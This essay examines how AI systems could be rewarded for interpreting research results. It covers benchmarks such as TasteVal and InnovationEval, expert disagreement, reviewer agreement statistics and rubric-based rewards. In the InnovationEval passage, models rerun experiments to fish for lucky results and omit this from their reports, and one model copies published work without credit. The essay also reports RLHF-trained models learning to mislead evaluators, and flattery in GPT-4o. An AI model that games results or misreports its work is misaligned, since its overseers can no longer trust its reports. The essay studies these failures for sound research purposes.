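So far, very few AI systems learn from physical experiments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found nine systems that complete the cycle from hypothesis to test and back. A program does the checking in seven of them, and another has only its developers' claim to support it. Physical experiments have independently validated only one, CAMEO, a materials system from 2020 that doesn't use a language model.

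Replication can also confirm a result without confirming its interpretation. In the nineteenth century, the English physician William Farr found that cholera killed more people in low-lying parts of London. He thought the cause was foul air that collected there. As Asimov Press explains, the real reason was that those districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. The pattern could have recurred in later epidemics, and a program that rewarded replication would have rewarded the foul-air theory each time.

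A better test had to distinguish between air and water as the cause of cholera. In 1854, the physician John Snow compared houses in the same London districts that bought water from two companies, one drawing from the Thames in the city and the other from further upstream. Houses supplied from the city had about eight times as many cholera deaths. This comparison could easily serve as a reward, but only because Snow had already thought of water as a possible cause and found a case where the two explanations led to different predictions.

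### Rewarding the next experiment

If no one can judge directly whether an interpretation is right, a program might measure how useful it is. The model would interpret a result, choose the next experiment and receive a reward if that experiment succeeded. A model that mistook a bug for a discovery would waste its next few experiments and receive less reward.

The program's definition of success matters a great deal. If an experiment succeeds when the model predicts its outcome correctly, the model can choose experiments whose outcomes are obvious. If success means a surprising outcome, the model will be rewarded for surprises caused by bugs. Raising a stated measure, such as a model's accuracy, is much harder to fake, but then the task becomes Carlsmith's number-go-up research.

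*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a measure of this kind to test models, though not to train them. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but TasteVal covers only the last two. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data and defending a model against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models can't learn them in advance.

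To separate taste from programming skill, TasteVal uses two AI agents. The Researcher, which is the model being tested, reads the task, describes an experiment in words, studies the report and decides what to try next. The Coder, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The Researcher sees its scores on one set of data, but its final score comes from a set it never sees. Each attempt can use 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours in total.

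Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same Coder under the same limits. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline. The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

They tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six attempts per task. The best, Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while one by an expert cost $9,123, including salary.

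The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months since. But a second measure, which compares only final scores, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. The two measures can differ because progress usually slows during an attempt. If an expert's score barely rises in the last 20 hours, a slightly better model may pass the expert's final score after 20 hours and get a multiplier of 2. Recent models have clearly improved on both measures, but "2.3 times the taste of an expert" suggests a bigger lead than the final scores may support.

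The interval is also wide because the multipliers for different tasks often differ by a factor of ten or more. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. When every model and the experts were rescored on the other seven, Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.25.

### Whether TasteVal measures taste

The obvious objection is that TasteVal measures how well models optimise a number. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that have a clear measure of progress and that a program can score quickly and with little noise. The models therefore don't have to decide what counts as success, which is often the hardest part of research.

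They tested this partly by hiding the measure in four of the tasks. They told the models that a final score existed but not how the program calculated it. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores. Still, both multipliers fell by about half, as one would expect if part of the models' success came from following a score.

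The records of the attempts contain more direct evidence about interpretation. In the records Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was worse at deciding whether an improvement was real. Its multiplier was still 1.68 on the seven tasks it attempted, which shows that a high score on TasteVal is compatible with weak interpretation.

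The researchers also had a model classify 540 final submissions by how original they were. None contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this result is weak evidence about how models compare with people. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing one and 8% changed a component. The tasks seem to reward combining known methods skilfully more than inventing new ones.

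The objection is therefore largely right about revolutions but too strong about ordinary research. A Researcher that misread every report would choose poor experiments and use up its 40 hours, so the final score does depend on interpretation. But the reward is very indirect, because one number at the end covers dozens of decisions. If a run included a bad reading and still ended in a good result, GRPO would reinforce the bad reading along with the other decisions.

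TasteVal also includes a more direct test, in which models predict an experiment's score from the task, a description of the experiment and the results of earlier ones. Across 1,173 experiments, always guessing the previous score gave an average scaled error of 0.61, while unavoidable noise accounted for at least 0.21. The models closed about half of the gap between the two. A program could reward each prediction separately, which would help identify which reading of the results was wrong. The model shouldn't then choose the experiments, since it could pick ones that are easy to predict.

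Rewarding whole attempts would be expensive. At $282 each, 5.3 million attempts would cost about $1.5 billion, though 10,000 would cost less than $3 million. Training might also expose weaknesses in the scoring that testing doesn't. An automated auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the four current leading models as cheating, but those models had not trained on TasteVal's score.

### Inventing a method and writing a paper

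Two other evaluations from 2026 gave models more freedom and produced much worse results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a form of backtesting from the research group Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen the paper to invent a training technique that worked as well.

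GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding improvements from repeated runs, the figure was 15%. The method also seems to be a copy of earlier work. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. If a method does nothing, but its score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. The models' records show that they recognised this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them in its own.

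These two models interpreted the result correctly in their reasoning and then reported something misleading. A reward for the improvement alone would encourage this. Using fresh runs that the model couldn't select would remove much of the incentive.

InnovationEval also shows how quickly a backtest becomes outdated. By the time Owen and Bye published their results, newer models had probably trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it, but still didn't match the original. Carrying out the idea was evidently difficult too, so a lack of new ideas doesn't fully explain the low scores.

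*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used human graders instead of an automated score. The study gave an agent using Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting changes in data. The agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional money for computing. The researchers who had written those two papers then graded the agent's papers as they would for a conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

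The agent did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments. Its hypotheses resembled the authors' own first ideas. Its main weakness was drawing conclusions from the results. It rejected promising ideas after small tests, some on data it had made up or selected by hand, and then presented the failures as findings. In one paper, it concluded from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signal existed inside the model, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

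When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agent added caveats and narrowed its claims, but it didn't reconsider its approach. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that it hid or misrepresented results. A second attempt at one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

| Evaluation | Task | Source of the score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Improve a stated measure | Program | 2.3 times the experts' compute efficiency |
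| InnovationEval | Invent a method as good as a published one | Program, with researchers checking the methods | 15% of the published method's gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open research question | Authors of the original papers | 2 out of 6 |

The models did worse as the tasks moved further from a fixed measure. The evidence is thin, because InnovationEval used one paper and Kirgis and colleagues used two. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. But the newer models in TasteVal don't fully explain the gap. Opus 4.8, which wrote both rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so it was roughly as good as the experts at choosing experiments when it had a number to follow. It failed badly in the papers, where it had to decide for itself what the evidence showed.

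### Ordinary results and rare revolutions

Most surprising results don't overturn a theory, and a model that could reliably recognise bugs, chance effects and minor corrections would be very useful. Automated rewards for this seem feasible, because a program can insert a bug in an analysis, repeat an experiment with new random seeds or score predictions about the next run. The examples of Einstein and Copernicus don't count against these methods.

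They do suggest a limit to what such training would teach. Suppose the accepted theory is at fault in one anomaly out of 1,000. A model that always attributes the anomaly to something else, with certainty, will be right 99.9% of the time, and its average reward under the Brier score is −0.001. A model that gives the theory a 0.1% chance of being wrong gets −0.000999. The difference is one millionth, far too small to distinguish from the noise of ordinary results during training.

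Making the rare cases count more in the reward would distort the model's forecasts. If the reward counted 1,000 times as much whenever the theory turned out to be wrong, the model would do best by giving every accepted theory about a 50% chance of being wrong, even when the conflicting result came from a broken instrument.

Giving extra weight to certain questions, whatever their answers turn out to be, would be safer. The Brier score stays proper if the designer chooses those questions before anyone knows the outcome. But choosing them is itself an interpretive judgement. In 1859, someone would have had to decide that Mercury's excess motion deserved more attention than the other small discrepancies in astronomy.

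## Why human evaluators disagree

If no program can score an interpretation, developers can ask experts to score it. But experts often disagree, and how that affects the reward depends on why they disagree. Suppose several experts grade how important it is that a new training method raised a model's accuracy by 2 points. Their grades could differ for four reasons.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What would reduce it |
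|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | One expert misreads the gain as 0.2 points | Checking the work |
| Vague instructions | One takes "important" to mean useful, another takes it to mean surprising | A clearer question |
| Different background beliefs | One has seen many such gains vanish on a second run | More evidence |
| Different weights on shared values | One cares most about the size of the gain, another about the simplicity of the method | Possibly nothing |

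Taking more care reduces only the disagreement caused by mistakes and vague instructions. The engineer and the biologist who drew different conclusions from one result had made no mistake, and rereading the report wouldn't have changed their priors. A further study could bring their beliefs closer, but its results would usually come too late for training. Differences in how evaluators weigh a theory's qualities are harder to resolve, because two people can agree on every fact and still want different things from a theory.

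One way to tell these sources of disagreement apart is to have each expert grade the same work again a month later. An expert who makes random slips will often give a different grade, while one with unusual beliefs or weights will usually give the same grade again.

Detailed instructions can also produce agreement that means very little. If the experts must grade importance only by the size of the gain, their grades will match almost perfectly, but only because whoever wrote the instructions has already decided how much each factor counts. He et al. make a related complaint that human ratings of explanations depend on the raters' expertise, the instructions and the context.

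### Kuhn's five values

The classic account of how people weigh shared values differently comes from the American historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977). He lists five characteristics of a good theory:

- **Accuracy:** its consequences agree with experiments and observations.
- **Consistency:** it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories.
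- **Scope:** it explains much more than the observations it was designed for.
- **Simplicity:** it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- **Fruitfulness:** it leads to new phenomena or new relationships between known ones.

Kuhn thought scientists share these values but can still disagree, because each value is imprecise and the values conflict. Simplicity, for example, can be judged in more than one way. Predicting a planet's position took about as much work in Copernicus's system as in Ptolemy's, so neither was simpler for astronomers, who had to make such predictions. But to explain only the broad features of the motions, such as why planets sometimes move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. This second kind of simplicity favoured Copernicus, but consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time relied on a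 motionless Earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work.

Even accuracy can favour both sides of a dispute. Eighteenth-century chemists had to choose between two theories of burning. One said that burning things combine with oxygen, and the other that they release a substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory explained the weights of substances before and after a reaction. The phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Suppose two chemists agree on how well each theory explains each of these facts, on a scale of 0 to 10. The first bases 70% of a theory's overall score on the weights of substances and 30% on the likeness of metals, and the second does the reverse, so they may prefer different theories.

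| Theory | Weights of substances | Likeness of metals | First chemist's total | Second chemist's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Phlogiston | 3 | 8 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

The scores are invented, but they show how two people can agree on all the evidence, calculate correctly and still choose different theories. In *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, the philosopher Ernan McMullin thinks something like this may have happened with Antoine Lavoisier, who developed the oxygen theory, and Joseph Priestley, who never accepted it. As far as McMullin can tell, they judged theories by the same sorts of criteria but may have weighted them differently.

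Someone still has to make this choice if a program replaces the chemists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes even the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity in curve fitting as a value judgement, and AIC and BIC balance the two differently. Salimi and colleagues suggest training models with rewards for explanatory virtues. A program could perhaps measure each virtue, but someone would still have to decide how much each one counts. Harman, who introduced inference to the best explanation, named simplicity, plausibility and scope among the relevant considerations but declined to say exactly what they are.

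Even one person can find it hard to combine the values. Suppose three theories rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on simplicity, and C, A, B on scope. Then A beats B on two of the three values, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no theory beats both of the others. The philosopher Samir Okasha used a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to argue that this problem is general. As *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* explains, he concluded that no function meeting certain desirable conditions can turn the separate rankings into an overall one.

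Grades carry more information than rankings, and using them avoids the circle that can arise when rankings are combined. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026) describes a method in which scientists grade each theory on each criterion, then combine the grades with Majority Judgment, a voting method based on the median. A theory graded "excellent", "good" and "poor" on three criteria gets "good" overall. Rational scientists can still give different grades and so choose different theories.

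People who agree on how probable a claim is may also disagree about whether to accept it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that accepting a claim depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. Two reviewers might both give a drug a 95% chance of being safe, but one rejects it because she worries about side effects, while the other approves it because he worries about patients who have no other treatment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Likewise, if developers ask graders for a probability instead of a verdict, the answer no longer depends on how bad they think an error would be, though it still depends on their background beliefs.

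### Whether scientists converge

Kuhn's critics accused him of reducing science to "mob psychology". He replied that scientists' reasons can be decisive for the group even if they don't compel each individual. The philosopher Wesley Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* uses Bayes' rule to explain how individuals who disagree could still reach a consensus. They may all use the same rule but start from different priors, which matter less as evidence accumulates.

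Suppose one scientist gives a theory a 50% chance of being true and another gives it 1%. They then see ten independent results, and both consider each result three times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Each result triples the odds, so all ten multiply them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The first scientist ends with a probability of 99.998% and the second with 99.8%.

As Salmon acknowledges, this works only if they agree about how likely the evidence is under each theory. If the sceptic thinks the results were just as likely without the theory, she stays at 1% however many she sees. Astronomers had this difficulty with Copernicus's theory. If the Earth moves around the Sun, the stars should seem to shift during the year, but nobody could detect a shift. Copernicus's supporters could answer that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. But before Newton, Salmon says,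 there seemed to be no reasonable way to judge how likely the missing shift was under their theory.

The philosopher Michael Shaffer (2008) argues that this defence of convergence requires people to share exactly the same background beliefs, which wide groups have probably never done. Convergence would then happen only within narrow groups. This requirement may be too strict, since people with roughly similar beliefs can also reach similar conclusions. But McMullin describes some scientific revolutions in which people disagreed about what counted as evidence. The Newtonians, for example, accepted a form of explanation that Descartes's followers thought improper.

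The philosopher John Norton raises a different objection to Kuhn's account in a course note, *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (University of Pittsburgh, 2011). He argues that the account would fit a cult as well as it fits science, because members of a cult can also share values, argue about how to apply them and give one another reasons. Norton says Kuhn never explains why his five values lead to the truth. He thinks this is easy to explain for consistency and accuracy but hard for simplicity. Agreement among graders is therefore not enough for a reward, because their shared standards must also favour true interpretations over false ones.

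Scientists have converged on many questions, including the motion of the Earth and the role of oxygen in burning, but this can take decades. A grader has to give a score during training, often while experts are still divided. A program that imposed one set of weights on the criteria for judging theories could also do harm. Kuhn points out that Copernicus's system might have been forgotten if nobody had preferred it for reasons other than accuracy.

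### Agreement beyond chance

To measure how often experts disagree, one can have two of them judge the same items and count the matches. The raw count can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers each accept 25 of 100 papers:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 12 | 13 |
| First reviewer rejects | 13 | 62 |

They agree on 12 acceptances and 62 rejections, or 74% of the papers. But two reviewers who each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would also agree often, mostly on rejections. They would both accept a paper with a probability of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 and both reject it with a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, for a total of 62.5%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

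kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two reviewers agree on 74% of papers, and chance alone would produce 62.5% agreement. Their agreement corrected for chance is (0.74 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) = 0.31, or about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If the first reviewer accepts a paper, the second accepts it 48% of the time, so the first reviewer's verdict is informative but far from reliable.

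Kappa doesn't identify the source of a disagreement. Two careless reviewers and two careful ones with different values can have the same kappa.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014, the programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees independently review about 170 of the 1,678 submissions, with reviewers assigned to the committees at random. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers in the final comparison, or 25.9%. Both accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.33.

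Seven years later, the chairs reanalysed the data and estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. They also found that higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones. The reviewers seem to have been better at recognising poor papers than at ranking good ones.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023) estimates that about half of the accepted papers would change if the process were run again. Agreement was even weaker on the top papers. One committee chose 29 papers for oral or spotlight presentations, the two categories above an ordinary poster, and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Random choices would have produced about 0.8 shared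 papers. If the conference had accepted only papers in those two categories, the committees would have agreed on about 95% of their decisions, almost all of them rejections, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would have been only 0.08.

These experiments are well designed because they assigned reviewers to committees at random. But when reviewers decide whether to recommend a paper, they judge its novelty, clarity and importance as well as what its results mean, so the disagreement could come from any of these.

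### Many analysts for the same data

Studies that give many teams the same data come closer to testing interpretation. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). These differences remained even though the teams had commented on one another's methods before finishing. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation.

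In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions about gambles. Each team judged whether the scans supported each of nine hypotheses. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority on a given hypothesis. No two teams processed the data in the same way, but many that disagreed had produced similar maps of brain activity. Part of the disagreement therefore came from the last steps, in which teams turned their maps into yes-or-no answers.

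In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau et al., 2022), 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About 60% of the teams' conclusions rejected the hypothesis, about a quarter supported it, and the rest said the data couldn't test it. Breznau and colleagues recorded more than 100 decisions the teams made, but over 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained. In a 2023 reply, Mathur and colleagues pointed out that nearly all the estimated effects were small, so the teams' results agreed more than their conclusions did.

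Breznau and colleagues also reported that the researchers' beliefs barely predicted their results. In 2024, the economist George Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the same experiment and found that teams who favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects on support for social policies, and teams who opposed it more negative ones. Even whether background beliefs matter seems to depend on how one analyses the data.

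Newer studies show that analysts also disagree on questions that aren't politically sensitive. In *Same data, different analysts* (2025), Gould and colleagues recruited 174 teams to analyse two ecology datasets. The teams mostly agreed that blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings, but their estimates ranged from a large effect to almost none, and a few showed the opposite effect. The average estimated effect of grass cover on eucalyptus seedlings was close to zero, but about a third of the estimates were statistically significant in one direction or the other.

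In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five researchers reanalyse it. Only 34% of the new results closely matched the original effect size, but 74% led to the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Researchers evidently agree more about a study's conclusion than about the exact effect size, which is encouraging for rewards that depend only on the conclusion.

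Most of the disagreement in these studies arose when the teams chose which variables to include and which model to fit, before there was a result to interpret. To test interpretation by itself, researchers would have to give everyone the same evidence and ask what it means. *Assessing Theoretical Conclusions With Blinded Inference to Investigate a Potential Inference Crisis* (Starns and colleagues, 2019) comes close. The researchers gave experts data from memory experiments and asked whether the conditions differed in how well people remembered or only in how willing they were to say they remembered. The experts' judgements of the same data varied substantially. Because the researchers knew what the experiments had changed, they could also tell who was right. A program could therefore reward this kind of interpretation, but only when the cause is known.

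### Experts grading AI answers and research ideas

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 79 researchers review ideas written by experts and by an AI system. To measure agreement, they split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and checked whether both groups put it in the top or the bottom quarter. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same method gave 66.0% for the 2021 NeurIPS reviews. Corrected for chance, these figures are 0.12 and 0.32, so judging an idea seems even less reliable than judging a finished paper.

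The first reviewers may have disagreed partly because nobody had tried the ideas yet, so they were guessing about facts that only experiments could supply. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 43 experts to carry out some of the ideas, and other experts reviewed the results. Scores for the AI system's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas.

More careful procedures produce higher agreement. In Baig and colleagues' study of safety proposals, agreement was 77%, or 0.54 after correcting for chance, but this covers only the labels that the researchers felt strongly confident about. A reward built from such labels would leave out questions that still divide experts, probably including many of the interesting ones.

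Evaluators also disagree about more routine work. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations compare AI-written documents, such as legal briefs, with documents by human experts, without telling them which was which. Two graders judging the same pair agreed about 71% of the time.

None of these studies isolates how people interpret results. Judging an idea partly means predicting how it will turn out, and judging a legal brief involves accuracy, presentation and usefulness. The people who rated AutoDiscovery's hypotheses judged belief, interest and usefulness more than what a result meant.

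### What a split vote does to a reward

Developers usually turn people's choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each answer a score and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Solving for the scores gives

score of A − score of B = ln(share preferring A ÷ share preferring B)

If 60 of 100 experts prefer interpretation A and 40 prefer B, the gap is ln(60 ÷ 40) = 0.41. With a 90/10 split it would be 2.20.

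If 60 of 100 experts vote for A and 40 vote for B, all 100 could be mildly unsure, each choosing A about 60% of the time, or 60 could be convinced of A and 40 convinced of B. The votes are the same in both cases, so the reward model learns the same gap of 0.41 between the scores. A dataset with one vote per person can't distinguish the two cases, but asking everyone twice would. Unsure experts would repeat their own answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while convinced experts would always repeat theirs.

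More votes help only when experts make independent errors. Suppose A is correct and each expert independently has a 60% chance of choosing it. A majority of 25 experts will then be right about 85% of the time, and a larger panel will do better still. If the experts are instead split into two convinced camps, a larger panel only gives a more precise estimate of each camp's size. If the camps are biologists and engineers, the developer can reverse the reward by hiring more engineers.

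Training can also turn a narrow majority into near-unanimity. Suppose a GRPO group contains four answers that give interpretation A and four that give B. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so A's answers get an advantage of +1 and B's get −1 whether the gap between their scores is 0.41 or 2.20. Without that division, a smaller gap produces smaller advantages, but training still pushes the model towards A.

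The penalty for moving away from the reference copy sets a limit to this. In theory, if the model began by giving A and B equally often, training stops when

odds of A over B = e^(gap ÷ strength of the penalty)

With a penalty strength of 1, the odds of A end at 1.5, so the model gives A 60% of the time, as the experts did. With a strength of 0.1, they end at 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time. A reader who asks the second model what a result means would hear the other view, held by 40% of the experts, only about 2% of the time.

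### Learning to persuade

Disagreement gives a model another way to raise its reward. If experts are split 60/40, an answer that argues more convincingly for its interpretation may win over some of the 40%, whether or not the interpretation is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported this effect after using ordinary human feedback to train models to answer questions about stories and write programs. People working under a time limit approved more of the trained models' answers, although the answers were correct no more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs.

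A 2026 re-examination, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. In the story task, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The reward model was given the question, the answers and the argument but not the story, so it couldn't check which answer was right. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question, according to a check by GPT-4o. Since the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, it could raise its reward only by sounding more convincing. When the re-examination repeated the original experiment, the model ended up choosing the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

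In the re-examination, both models then received the full story, the newer Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, and the model reasoned before answering. As reward rose during training, accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

This is good evidence against the original result, but it doesn't fully identify the cause. The re-examination attributes all of the reward hacking in the simulation to the missing text. But when the text was removed again and the other changes were kept, the hacking did not return and accuracy just stayed close to chance, so the newer model or the new prompts must have made some of the difference. The re-examination also re-ran only one of the original settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. It found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short, but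 didn't test whether this affected the result.

The original researchers replied that they left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators don't have time to read long documents. The re-examination objects that their paper never mentions the omission, and that a developer would normally treat it as a bug.

Both sides accept that training on approval can reward persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. It remains uncertain how large the effect is when the graders are experts who have the information they need.

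In the flawed experiment, the story existed but the reward model didn't receive it. When experts grade an answer to an open question, such as how to interpret a puzzling result, the evidence that would settle the question doesn't exist yet, so they have to rely much more on how convincing the argument sounds. The experiment may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary training on human feedback but a better guide to training on open questions of interpretation.

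## Substitutes for a checker: rubrics, model judges and predicted approval

Experts can't grade the millions of answers in a large training run, so where no checker exists, developers have a model estimate the grade. People's judgement still shapes the reward, but most of it enters before training starts, at a point that depends on the method.

| Substitute | What happens during training | Where the human judgement is |
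|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A model predicts which answers people would prefer | Comparisons that people made beforehand |
| Model judge | A language model reads an answer and grades it | The judge's own training and its instructions |
| Model judge with a reference answer | The judge compares the answer with a stored one | The reference answer |
| Rubric | The judge checks the answer against a list of criteria | The choice of criteria and their weights |
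| Predicted approval | A model predicts how a community would receive the work | The community's past decisions, such as what to cite |

All five are automatic, but the grade is still a model's estimate, and training may reinforce answers that score well only because of errors in that estimate. Reward models often respond to length or formatting, according to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, because those features tended to accompany good answers in their training data. A model judge that returns one overall grade has a similar weakness, and it is hard to tell what the grade depended on. Rubrics are meant to fix this by splitting the grade into parts.

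### How a rubric becomes a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions. They did the same with about 20,000 science questions. One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but he should receive only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky.

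First, a language model reads the question and the reference answer and writes the criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers give these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Next, a model judge, here OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Finally, a program combines the decisions:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

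Suppose an answer does the calculation correctly but recommends the full 780 mEq at once. The table shows a slightly simplified rubric and a strict judge's decisions.

| Criterion | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No |
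| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | Yes |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too quickly | 0.9 | No |

The reward is 2.0 ÷ 5.3 = 0.38, although the question asked only for the dose and the answer gets it wrong. A lenient judge might also accept the fourth criterion, because the answer shows the steps to 780 mEq. The reward would then be 0.51.

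Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, but nobody can inspect how the judge weighs the criteria.

A model trained with this second method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, than a model trained with a judge that had no rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, it scored up to 7% higher. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points. The advantage over a model trained with a judge that had a reference answer was small.

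In a further experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, varying what the judge received.

| What the judge had besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

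A model can evidently write criteria as useful as an expert's if it has a good answer to work from. Much of the human judgement in these rubrics therefore comes from the reference answers.

The HealthBench gains probably overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the main test. HealthBench also grades by rubric, so it favours whatever habits a model learns from training on rubrics. The gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have these problems, but it was much smaller.

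### A rubric for an unexpected result

The bicarbonate rubric could name the right dose because its author already had the answer. Suppose the task is instead to explain an unexpected experimental result: a model trained on half of a dataset scored 4 points higher than the same model trained on all of it. A short rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | How to grade it |
|---|---|
| Reports both scores correctly | A program can compare them with the records |
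| States how much the score varies between repeated runs | A program can calculate this if someone repeated the runs |
| Considers chance, a bug and bad examples in the unused half | A judge can see whether the answer discusses each one |
| Proposes an experiment whose outcome depends on which explanation is right | A judge can often tell, but may make mistakes |
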